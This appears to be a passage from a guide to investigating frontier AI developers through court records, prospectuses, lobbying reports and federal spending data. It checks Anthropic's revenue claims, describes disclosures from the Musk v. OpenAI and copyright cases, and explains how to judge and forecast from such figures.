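Total revenue was therefore well above $5 billion by 9 March. If Anthropic had sold the same amount every day of the first quarter, it would have taken in $3.6 billion in the 68 days to 9 March. Sales were rising, so the true amount was probably lower. An estimate based on the announced run rates is about $2.5 billion. Total revenue on the day Rao signed was therefore probably between $7.5 billion and $8.6 billion, which makes Rao's statement true, but only as a lower bound.

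The same figures allow a direct test of the run rates. The table compares the sales in the prospectus with the sales implied by the announced run rates. The implied sales assume that the run rate rose steadily between announcements, and that the October 2025 figure dates from the middle of the month and the December one from the end. The actual figure for the first half of 2025 comes from *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

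| Period | Sales implied by run rates | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.32 billion | $0.38 billion |
| January–June 2025 | $1.04 billion | $1.16 billion |
| All of 2025 | $4.35 billion | $4.6 billion |
| January–March 2026, assuming no growth after 3 March | $3.7 billion | $4.7 billion |

In every period, actual sales were higher than the run rates implied. This rough method can't show that each announcement was accurate, but it rules out a general overstatement of 25% to 35%.

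Anthropic's formula helps explain the direction of the gap. According to a Reuters Breakingviews passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscriptions. When sales are growing fast, sales from the last 28 days understate the current pace.

The critics' arithmetic was mostly sound, but they misread the sworn figure, treating "exceeding $5 billion" as an estimate rather than a minimum. They also assumed that "to date" meant up to 9 March. A forum thread started by latinodev quotes another part of the Breakingviews article, in which an unnamed source explained that the $5 billion covered 2023 to December 2025. The prospectus supports this, because the total at the end of December was only $27 million above $5 billion.

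flyingpenguin did notice a sign of the mistake. The run rates since December alone implied about $4.25 billion, which would have left less than $750 million for the company's whole earlier history, an impossibly small amount. The post took this as proof that the run rates were wrong. It could equally have been a reason to ask what period the $5 billion covered.

flyingpenguin also argued that Rao, who wanted to impress a court, would have used the largest number available. The context suggests the opposite motive. Rao was arguing that the government's actions could scare off investors, and that Anthropic needed them because it had raised more than $60 billion to fund its operations despite its sales. A lower sales figure helped that argument.

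The two numbers in that sentence probably have different end dates. *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026) reports that $110.8 billion of the $141 billion Anthropic has raised came in the first half of 2026. That leaves only about $30 billion from before 2026, so the "more than $60 billion" must include money raised this year, while the revenue figure seems to stop in December. Rao's wording was therefore careless at best, and a reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic's sales were a third lower than they were.

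Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, repeated the argument in May in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* to dispute press reports of $4.8 billion in first-quarter revenue, a figure that turned out to be nearly right.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The lawsuit produced the most detailed public record of any frontier developer's early years.

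In late 2024 Musk's lawyers published emails in which OpenAI's founders argued over who should control the company. In September 2017 Sutskever, then its research director, warned Musk that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. Sutskever also asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him. The emails hurt both sides because they show that the other founders were considering a for-profit company within two years of promising a nonprofit, and that Musk was negotiating for control of one.

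Brockman's private notes from 2017 became public in January 2026. In one, he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another, he wrote that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and changed its form three months later, "it was a lie". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers drew on the notes when she sent the case to trial.

OpenAI then published longer passages from Brockman's diary and accused Musk's lawyers of cutting out context, including Musk's support for a for-profit arm. The diary is good evidence of what Brockman was thinking, but weaker evidence of what the founders decided or told Musk, because people often use a diary to try out ideas they later reject.

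The case also revealed new details about November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days. In an October 2025 deposition (sworn questioning by the other side's lawyers before trial), Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also testified that after the dismissal the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI.

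Under questioning, Sutskever acknowledged that much of the memo relied on Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. The deposition therefore establishes what Sutskever told the board and where much of it came from, but not that Altman lied. A reader with only the memo would not have known how much of it was second-hand.

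The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026).

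That finding concerned whether Musk had sued in time. The Free Press Journal (2026) gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed the federal lawsuit in August 2024, so a trust claim he could have brought before August 2021 was too late. The jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

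The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). It would be wrong to cite the verdict as proof that OpenAI kept its promises, or the diary as proof that it broke them. Musk vowed to appeal, according to *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (PBS, 2026).

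Musk tweeted in 2023 that he had given OpenAI about $100 million. His lawsuit against OpenAI corrected that figure to $38 million.

### How Anthropic and Meta obtained books

Authors sued Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* over the use of their books to train AI models. Before the lawsuits, outsiders could only guess where most of the books came from. Discovery showed that both companies had downloaded huge pirate collections, including Library Genesis (LibGen).

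| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Pirated sources | At least 5 million copies from LibGen and 2 million from another pirate library | LibGen and other pirate libraries, through file-sharing software |
| Evidence of who was involved | Co-founder Ben Mann downloaded the LibGen copies in 2021 | A memo recorded approval to use LibGen after "escalation to MZ" |
| Ruling on training | Fair use | Fair use in this case, because the authors offered too little evidence of harm to their sales |
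| Ruling on the pirated copies | Anthropic violated authors' rights by keeping them in a central library | The judge left open whether Meta had also shared files while downloading |

"MZ" is Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The phrase shows that the question was escalated to him, but not how he answered. In a deposition, he said he had barely heard of LibGen. In another message, a Meta engineer worried that downloading the files on a company laptop "doesn't feel right". A third message suggested that licensing even one book would weaken Meta's fair use argument. Together, the messages are good evidence that staff saw a legal risk, but they do not settle whether the conduct was illegal, which was for the judge to decide.

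Anthropic later bought printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Judge William Alsup ruled that this was legal. A jury was due to consider damages for the pirated copies in December 2025, but Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion before the trial. A new judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

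Estimates of what Anthropic could have lost at trial varied widely. Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit*, written before the settlement, put the legal maximum in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The law sets damages at between $750 and $150,000 per work, so the total depends on how many works count. Anthropic had saved more than 7 million copies, but many were duplicates or lacked a timely copyright registration. The final list had 482,460 works, which would put damages between about $362 million and $72 billion. The settlement was about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees, roughly four times the legal minimum.

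A settlement of this size is evidence that Anthropic took the risk seriously, but it isn't a court's estimate of the harm, and no jury ever made one. The settlement's site, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, has the approval order and a tool for looking up works, and is a safer source than press summaries. For example, the summary of Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* gives the amount as $1.5 million instead of $1.5 billion.

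The same article reports that some authors who left the settlement are suing separately, and that Anthropic says they sued too late under a three-year limit. If this defence works as it did for OpenAI, those cases could also end without a ruling on Anthropic's conduct.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of Times articles almost word for word. OpenAI's lawyers responded that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts to get these results.

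Both statements could be true. The examples show that the model could reproduce articles, but not how often it did so for ordinary users, which matters for judging the harm to the newspaper. To find out, the Times and other publishers asked for ChatGPT's records. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

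The public cannot read those conversations. The other side's lawyers and experts receive them under a protective order that bars them from sharing the material. Outsiders will probably learn only what becomes public through the experts' reports or a trial.

Related lawsuits by authors, which the court is handling together with this one, revealed that OpenAI had deleted two sets of training data taken from LibGen. OpenAI admits deleting them, but its reasons are in dispute. The authors have fought to see what OpenAI's staff and lawyers wrote about the deletion at the time.

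### What the Google search case revealed about AI developers

Some of the best disclosures come from cases in which the developer is not a party. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. During the remedies stage in spring 2025, the judge needed to know whether AI chatbots were becoming serious competitors, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had to supply information.

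One internal Google document compared the number of people using chatbots in March 2025:

| Chatbot | Monthly users | Daily users | Daily as a share of monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 350 million | 35 million | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 600 million | 160 million | 27% |

The Gemini row comes from Google's own records, but the ChatGPT row is Google's estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, the monthly totals greatly understate ChatGPT's lead, because its users came back far more often. Companies usually choose which user figure to announce, and an internal comparison is one of the few places where outsiders can see several together.

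Google's stake in Anthropic also became public through this case. The government had proposed making Google sell its holdings in AI companies, and Anthropic objected. In March 2025 the New York Times reported from Anthropic's court papers that Google owned 14% of the company, could own no more than 15%, and had no voting rights or board seats. Google was due to invest another $750 million that year through convertible debt. Anthropic's prospectus appeared 19 months later.

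The case also made public an OpenAI strategy document about turning ChatGPT into a "super assistant", and testimony from an OpenAI executive that the company would be interested in buying Google's Chrome browser. The document is good evidence of OpenAI's plans in early 2025. The testimony calls for more caution, since OpenAI stood to gain from a forced sale of Chrome, which the judge declined to order in September 2025.

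The monopoly ruling is a court finding, but the user numbers and the size of the stake are evidence from company records, and the judge did not need to decide whether each figure was exact. A tracker has to search CourtListener for the developer's name in other companies' cases to find such disclosures.

### What litigants and courts keep out of view

Lawyers attach the pages that help their client. Anthropic's lawyers chose all 27 exhibits that one of them filed with the company's request for emergency relief. The government compiled the official record of its own decision. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Judge Lin allowed Anthropic to add evidence from outside that record.

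Readers can correct for selective quotation by checking the other side's reply, which often quotes the sentences that the first side left out, as OpenAI did with Brockman's notes. Deposition excerpts keep their original page numbers, so a jump from page 41 to page 97 shows how much is missing. The other side can usually file the missing pages if they change the meaning. If it doesn't, they may contain little that helps its case.

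Court documents also cover only the matters in dispute. Musk's claims depended on what the founders had promised, so the record contains many emails about control and money. OpenAI's leaders may often have discussed other subjects that don't appear in the record.

Sealing removes more information from the public record. In the federal court that handles most of these cases, a party that wants to keep part of a document secret files a redacted version and a motion to seal the rest. If the document bears on the outcome of the case, the party must show "compelling reasons", such as protecting a trade secret, and avoiding embarrassment is not enough. In January 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Meta's request to seal messages about pirated books and wrote that the request's purpose was "to avoid negative publicity".

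The docket lists each motion to seal, and the motion often describes the hidden material in general terms. If the judge denies the motion, the party normally has to file an unredacted version within days, under a new entry number. A tracker who downloaded only the first version would miss it, so it helps to set an alert for every case with a pending sealing motion. Journalists and other outsiders can also ask the judge to unseal a document.

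When a case settles before trial, the public loses the testimony that a trial would have produced. A trial in *Bartz* would have put Anthropic's staff on the witness stand to explain the downloads, as the trial in *Musk v. OpenAI* put OpenAI's founders on the stand. Sealed documents already filed with the court can still become public after a settlement. In January 2026, months after Anthropic agreed to settle, the court unsealed documents about "Project Panama", the company's plan to "destructively scan all the books in the world". But documents that the lawyers exchanged and never filed are not court records, and outsiders have no general right to see them.

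## Judging how reliable and how late a filing is

Court exhibits, tax returns, contract records and prospectuses go through different checks before the public sees them, and some go through none. In the strictest check, SEC staff read drafts of a prospectus and ask questions, but they don't compare the numbers with the company's bank records. Anthropic's prospectus carried a warning on its cover that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents.

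### Six questions to ask about any figure

1. Does the definition match the question? Write down the period, the unit and what the figure includes. If these don't fit, the figure can't answer the question, however carefully someone checked it.
2. Who signed it? Most of a company's directors sign its prospectus, along with its chief executive and finance chief. A contract record comes from a government official, and the supplier may never see it.
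3. Did an outsider check it? An audit counts for much more than a review, and a review for more than nothing.
4. What is the penalty for an error, and does anyone enforce it?
5. Which way would the filer gain by being wrong? A company about to sell shares gains by overstating its revenue. A figure that embarrasses the filer deserves more trust.
6. Does an independent document agree? It has to come from someone with separate records, such as a customer, supplier or shareholder.

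The answers give a rough grade. A figure gets an A if an auditor has tested it, a B if someone signed it at real legal risk but nobody audited it, a C if it is the filer's own estimate and penalties are rare, and a D if no filing supports it. Agreement with an independent document raises the grade by one. A figure with the wrong definition gets no grade.

This scale is only a rule of thumb. The table applies it to five figures. The figure for Anthropic's revenue comes from Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's page that draws on the prospectus.

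| Figure | Question | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 revenue, $4.585 billion | What did it sell in 2025? | A |
| Anthropic's revenue for July–September 2026, $16.956 billion | What did it sell that quarter? | B, because nobody has audited it yet |
| Anthropic's lobbying expenses for April–June 2026, $1.97 million | What did it spend on federal lobbying? | C |
| Anthropic's run rate of $47 billion in late May 2026 | How fast was it selling at the time? | D when announced; second-quarter revenue times four later gave $46.2 billion |
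| OpenAI's Pentagon contract ceiling, $200 million | What has the Pentagon promised to pay? | None, because a ceiling is not a promise |

### How often lobbying reports are wrong

The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, checks a sample of lobbying reports every year. For its latest report, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), it picked 101 of 71,497 LD-2 reports at random, interviewed the lobbyists and asked them for written proof.

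GAO estimated that lobbyists could document the amount of money in 94% of LD-2 lobbying reports, and about 2% of those amounts were wrong by $10,000 or more. Lobbyists had proof of every individual lobbyist's work for only 80% of reports, and about 22% of reports may have left out a lobbyist's earlier government job. The dollar totals are therefore the most reliable part of an LD-2, and a blank space for past jobs is weak evidence that a lobbyist never worked in government. GAO also compared 160 reports of lobbyists' political donations with election records and estimated that 7% of all such reports omit at least one donation.

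These rates have margins of error of up to 10 percentage points for most items. They also measure whether lobbyists can document their reports more than whether the reports are accurate. The law does not require lobbyists to keep supporting documents, so a missing document does not prove an error, and any documents GAO sees come from the lobbyists themselves. GAO does not look for people who lobby without registering or check whether a report covers all of a lobbyist's work.

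The sample included no frontier developers. The closest was C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. GAO also found that it had miscalculated some results for 2016 to 2024, understating compliance by up to 11 percentage points, so older editions should be read with care.

Enforcement is weak. The prosecutors responsible reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025. They received 12,391 referrals about missing reports for the years 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46% of these cases. The maximum penalty of five years in prison is therefore weak evidence that people fill in the form carefully.

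### How often federal spending records are wrong

Inspectors general, who oversee federal agencies from within, last had to audit their agencies' spending data in 2021. According to GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2022), 45 of 57 rated the data "excellent" or higher, but 37 found errors in dollar amounts. Data with such errors can still rate highly because the rating combines many tests, including whether the agency submitted its data on time. The dollar errors matter more than the rating to someone who needs one contract's value.

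The legal requirement for these audits then expired, as Arkin told senators, and agencies now certify their own contract data. GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2025) found that only 36 of 70 agencies confirmed completing the required quality report for 2023. The other 34 accounted for just 0.26% of contract money, but 19 of the 24 reports that GAO examined were late. By August 2026, the White House budget office had not addressed any of GAO's five recommendations to it.

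Errors are more common in records of other transaction agreements, the flexible contracts that the Pentagon used for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Pentagon reported to Congress 48 standard production contracts that followed prototype agreements, but GAO found that only seven of them were standard production contracts. Officials had accidentally left a field out of the data collection form. Anyone checking whether a developer's prototype agreement led to a larger contract should therefore read the contract itself.

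The Pentagon also awards many of these agreements through consortia, groups of companies with a shared manager. GAO checked 2,431 consortium records and found that 84% correctly named the company doing the work. The other 395 named the manager, so a search for the company would have missed them.

Subaward records are even worse. According to Arkin, GAO found one for $1 quintillion and five others for amounts larger than the US economy. In the same review, which covered grants, GAO judged that 26% of the subaward records unrelated to COVID-19 were likely duplicates.

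Auditors could not reach an opinion on the Pentagon's accounts for 2025, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Independent Auditor’s Reports on the DoD FY 2025 Financial Statements*. This finding covers the department's accounts as a whole and does not give an error rate for its contract records.

### Errors in tax returns and company accounts

Research on Form 990 is older and mostly concerns how charities classify their costs. *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) describes a study of more than 220,000 returns in which over a third of organisations reported no fundraising costs and one in eight reported no management costs. On closer examination, 75% to 85% of these organisations were reporting costs incorrectly. The errors made charities look thriftier to donors, as the fifth question would lead us to expect.

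OpenAI's nonprofit had little reason to make that error in 2024, when it received only $4,433 in contributions. Its returns may contain other errors. Nobody audited its accounts that year, and these studies did not test mission statements or the value of a stake in a business.

For listed companies, the best-known estimate of fraud comes from *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023). The paper estimates that about 10% of large US listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a range of 7% to 14%, and that only a third of frauds are detected. It bases this on companies that came under unusual scrutiny after their auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002. When a company decides that investors should no longer rely on its earlier accounts, it must announce this on Form 8-K under Item 4.02, so it is worth setting up an alert for that item.

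The SEC has also brought cases over false claims about AI. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for misstating how they used AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed restaurant technology company, had misled investors about its voice assistant for drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the product removed the need for human order-takers, but people were helping with the vast majority of orders.

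These false statements were about what a product could do, and auditors don't test that part of a filing. The number of cases is a poor guide to how common such statements are, because the SEC chooses which companies to pursue. None of these studies or cases focuses specifically on frontier developers, so the rates are only a starting point for judging a developer's filing.

### How late the information was in seven cases

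| Information | Event | Public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lobbying, April–June 2026 | Quarter ended 30 June 2026 | 20 July 2026 (deadline) | 20 days, or 110 for a meeting on 1 April |
| Anthropic's third-quarter revenue | Quarter ended 30 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | 33 days |
| Monthly price of Anthropic's first SpaceX contract | May 2026 | By 4 June 2026 | At most 34 days |
| OpenAI's Cyber Command contract | October 2025 | Mid-January 2026 | About 90 days, plus at least nine weeks before a journalist wrote about it |
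| Mission wording in OpenAI's 2024 tax return | Tax year ended 31 December 2024 | By January 2026 | Up to 13 months |
| Anthropic's 2023 revenue | Year ended 31 December 2023 | 26 October 2026 | 1,030 days |
| Ilya Sutskever's email warning Elon Musk about control of OpenAI | September 2017 | November 2024 | About seven years |

The SpaceX lag is an upper limit because it is based on a 4 June article by Your AI Reference (2026) that already cited SpaceX's prospectus. The lag for OpenAI's return depends on which event it is measured from. Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, so if OpenAI chose the new wording around then, the public could read it within about 11 weeks.

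Anthropic published its 2023 revenue 1,030 days after the year ended and its third-quarter 2026 revenue 33 days after the quarter ended, although the two filings were only a week apart. Most of the difference in delay comes from when it decided to sell shares. No public filing yet gives OpenAI's 2023 revenue.

Press reports partly filled the gap, with mixed accuracy. SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI startup Anthropic reportedly on track to deliver $850M* (2023) reported that Anthropic had told investors in September 2023 that its run rate was $100 million. The prospectus later showed revenue of $41 million for all of 2023. Both figures could be correct if the company was growing quickly, but a later series from InterCapital's analysts puts the run rate at only about $87 million in January 2024. Either sales fell that winter, which seems unlikely, or the two run rates were based on different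 definitions, or one of them was wrong.

A lag also makes a correct figure misleading when a company is growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026. Using the first quarter's total to estimate the second would have given a figure 59% too low, and using the second quarter's to estimate the third would have given one 32% too low. Writing the last day of the period next to every figure in a spreadsheet helps, because the filing date makes old numbers look newer than they are.

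### True figures that answer another question

Sacra's page on Anthropic lists "Revenue" of $80 billion for 2026 at the top. According to the text below, this is Sacra's own estimate of annualised revenue at the end of October. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion. Even if it earned revenue at the $80 billion annual rate for the whole fourth quarter, its total for the year would be about $53 billion.

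InterCapital reports that Dario Amodei said Anthropic grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026. In InterCapital's own series, the run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early spring, a little more than threefold. Sales that triple every quarter grow 81-fold in a year, so Amodei's figure was probably an annualised rate, with the word "annualised" left out.

Losses cause the same confusion. For the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $104.0 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion, and most of the gap again came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. (The range of estimates for OpenAI's quarterly loss has similar causes.)

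### Missing records

A search that finds nothing is good evidence only if the database would normally contain the record. Arkin's testimony makes it possible to put a number on this for one group of federal research awards to small businesses. GAO estimated that about 70% of them involved a subcontractor or consultant, but only 10% of the awards it reviewed had any subaward information on USAspending. Out of 100 such awards, 90 would have no record, and about 60 of those 90 would still involve somebody else. An empty search result would be wrong about two times in three. (Some of these payments may have been too small to need reporting, which explains the silence but doesn't make it more informative.)

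Frontier developers rarely receive awards of this kind, so the exact rate does not apply to them. Researchers can still use the same method, which is to check what share of known cases the database contains before concluding anything from an empty result.

The same mistake is easy to make with lobbying. Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) took effect on 19 March 2024, so a search for reports that Anthropic itself filed for 2023 would find none, although it paid outside firms $210,000 to lobby that year. Searching for Anthropic as a client would find those firms' reports.

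### One document behind many articles

On 29 September 2026, four weeks before Anthropic's prospectus became public, several outlets described a leaked draft. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) both put computing commitments at $518 billion. Dina was relaying Reuters. Two articles with the same unusual number on the same day should count as one source until there is evidence that the writers had separate access to the draft.

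Dina and Almazora were probably describing the same accounts, though their different headline losses for 2025 could make their reports look independent. Dina gave $42 billion and Almazora more than $8 billion, but Dina also mentioned a $34 billion accounting charge, and subtracting it leaves $8 billion.

The pattern repeated on 26 October, when Nolan and EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) reported the same results from the public filing. Their agreement shows that both copied the figures correctly, but it is not further evidence that Anthropic's accounts are right.

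Amazon's quarterly report is closer to real confirmation. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes it as recording "upward adjustments of approximately $50.5 billion" on Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026, because of the price in Anthropic's funding rounds. Amazon keeps its own books and faces its own penalties for false statements, so the report supports what was known about that price, but it is not evidence about Anthropic's revenue.

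### Descriptions of a prospectus that nobody could read

When Anthropic announced its confidential draft prospectus on 1 June 2026, it published no accounts. Articles that appeared soon afterwards handled this in very different ways:

| Article | What it did | How it compares with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Your AI Reference | Gave Anthropic "$10 billion in annual revenue" for the previous year | The accounts later showed $4.585 billion |
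| MediaPost | Told advertisers what "the latest financial disclosures" revealed | Anthropic had disclosed no accounts |
| Patience | Reported the confidential submission and a run rate of $47 billion | Correctly labelled as a run rate |
| Augment | Called its article a reconstruction and listed what only the filing could answer | Open about the gaps |

The $10 billion in Your AI Reference was probably an unlabeled run rate, since Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Read as annual revenue, it was more than twice the true amount. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* said that business customers were driving Anthropic's growth. That was probably right, and InterCapital put their share of revenue at about 85%, but a reader would have thought the claim came from the filing and trusted it more than it deserved.

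Patience (2026) used only public information in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* listed the cost of revenue, the product mix and the gap between run rates and audited revenue among the things outsiders could not yet know.

It is usually impossible to tell whether a person or a program wrote such an article, and these mistakes don't show which. Language models make similar mistakes, and professionals can miss them. In May 2025 Anthropic's lawyers apologised to a court in a copyright case after using Claude to format a citation. The article was real and the link worked, but Claude had given the wrong title and authors.

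The same checks work for both kinds of writer. A reader can look up on EDGAR whether the filing was public on the day the article appeared. If it wasn't, the contents came from a leak, an older announcement or a guess, and a careful writer will say which. If it was, the reader can search the filing for the exact digits and read the whole sentence around them. Anyone using a language model to summarise a filing can give it the document itself, ask for a page number with every figure, and then open some of those pages, starting with the figures that matter most.

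## Forecasting from filings

Forecasters can use filings to estimate past results that are still unpublished, such as last quarter's revenue, to project quantities, such as next year's computing capacity, or to predict decisions, such as a stock-market listing. They can score some estimates of revenue and profit against Anthropic's prospectus, but they have much less evidence for judging predictions of decisions.

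### Scoring the press reports on Anthropic

In May 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges* reported first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion. Anthropic had told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million in the second quarter. Quartz (2026) gave the same figures, citing the Wall Street Journal and Reuters. The table compares these and later reports with the unaudited results in Anthropic's filings.

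| Estimate | Reported | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue, $4.8 billion | May | $4.73 billion | 1.5% too high |
| Second-quarter revenue, $10.9 billion | May | $11.56 billion | 5.7% too low |
| Second-quarter profit before share-based pay, $559 million | May | About $2.2 billion | About 75% too low |
| Second-quarter revenue, "over $11.5 billion" | 15 August | $11.56 billion | At most 0.5% too low |
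| Third-quarter revenue, $16.8 billion | Mid-October | $16.96 billion | 0.9% too low |
| Third-quarter adjusted margin, 11% | Mid-October | 15% | 4 points too low |

The August figure comes from *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). Mowshowitz relays the October figures from Bloomberg.

It would be easy to score the profit projection against the wrong number. The prospectus gives an operating profit of $974 million, which makes $559 million look 43% too low. But the projection left out share-based pay, as PYMNTS notes, and the $974 million doesn't. Adjusted operating profit is a closer match. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts the adjusted margin at 19% for the second quarter, or about $2.2 billion, nearly four times the projection. (The adjusted figure also leaves out donation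 charges, which the projection may have included.)

The profit error is much larger than the revenue error because profit is the difference between two large numbers. The projection implied costs of about $10.3 billion, but actual costs on the adjusted measure were about $9.4 billion. Revenue was $0.7 billion higher than projected. The lower costs and higher revenue both raised profit above the projection.

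The revenue projection was also partly an estimate of revenue already earned, since 51 of the quarter's 91 days had passed by 21 May. Anthropic's run rate was more accurate. The $47 billion that Fortune (2026) reported for May was only 1.7% above the second quarter's annualised revenue. This was partly luck, because a run rate from late May mostly reflects sales in the middle of the quarter, which are usually close to the quarter's average.

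A correct forecast can still mislead people about profit. In September, *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) reported the company's forecast. Anthropic did make an adjusted profit, but under standard accounting it had an operating loss of $567 million.

In summer 2025, Anthropic's guidance to investors suggested that it would not make a full-year profit until at least 2028, according to PYMNTS. One profitable quarter hasn't proved that guidance wrong, because the company still had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

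### How far a trend can be trusted

A forecast should do better than a simple rule, such as assuming that revenue will grow by the same percentage as in the previous quarter. The filings contain enough quarterly figures to test that rule five times:

| Quarter | Rule's forecast | Actual revenue | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.65 billion | $1.38 billion | 19% too high |
| October–December 2025 | $2.43 billion | $2.04 billion | 19% too high |
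| January–March 2026 | $3.01 billion | $4.73 billion | 36% too low |
| April–June 2026 | $10.97 billion | $11.56 billion | 5% too low |
| July–September 2026 | $28.2 billion | $16.96 billion | 66% too high |

The rule was slightly more accurate than Anthropic's own projection for the second quarter of 2026, but it was wrong by $11 billion for the third. Nobody outside the company could have applied it properly at the time, because the quarterly figures became public only in October.

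Forecasts based on longer trends have failed too. In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's run rate had been growing about tenfold a year. Extending that trend from $9 billion at the end of 2025 gives about $23.5 billion at the end of May, half the announced $47 billion. Epoch AI also calculated that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026 if both companies' trends continued. Anthropic did overtake OpenAI on their announced run rates, but filings can't confirm this until OpenAI publishes its accounts.

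The two explanations for the third-quarter slowdown lead to very different forecasts. In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) writes that growth may continue exponentially or that demand for Anthropic’s products may be close to saturation. A forecaster could give each possibility a probability instead of fitting a single trend line to the data.

Anthropic's commitments indicate how much revenue it needs. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion falls due between October 2026 and the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. If compute stayed at 48% of revenue, as in the second quarter, Anthropic would need to average about $221 billion a year in revenue, more than three times its third-quarter pace. The commitments are evidence of the company's confidence but not independent evidence of demand.

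### Turning a commitment into power and chips

People who study AI progress often want to know how much computing capacity a developer will have, but contracts rarely state this in comparable units. The example below converts the $70.7 billion that Anthropic must pay in the 12 months to September 2027 into average power in gigawatts (GW) and an equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a yardstick.

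| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Payments due | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| Share that buys capacity running that year | 70% | 100% |
| Price of one gigawatt for a year | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Average power | 3.3 GW | 7.1 GW |
| H100 equivalents per gigawatt | 0.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Computing capacity | 3.0 million H100s | 10.6 million H100s |

The 70% is a guess. Some payments may be deposits or purchases of equipment that won't run until later, and the published total does not separate them.

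The lower price is close to the estimated cost of supplying a gigawatt, about $7 billion a year for chips and $2.7 billion for the building and electricity. The higher price leaves room for the supplier's profit. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, reportedly $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 GW, works out to about $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year.

Anthropic's past spending gives a rough check on the price. Its compute bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter, or $22.4 billion a year at that rate. 22V Research (2026) estimates that the company had 2 GW of capacity at the start of 2026, which implies $11.2 billion per gigawatt per year, or less if capacity had grown by spring.

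Prices can be far outside this range. Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX costs $15 billion a year. Augment describes Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, as having 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power. If the contract covered only that site, the price would be $50 billion per gigawatt a year. Either the contract covers more machines or Anthropic agreed to pay a very high price for quick access.

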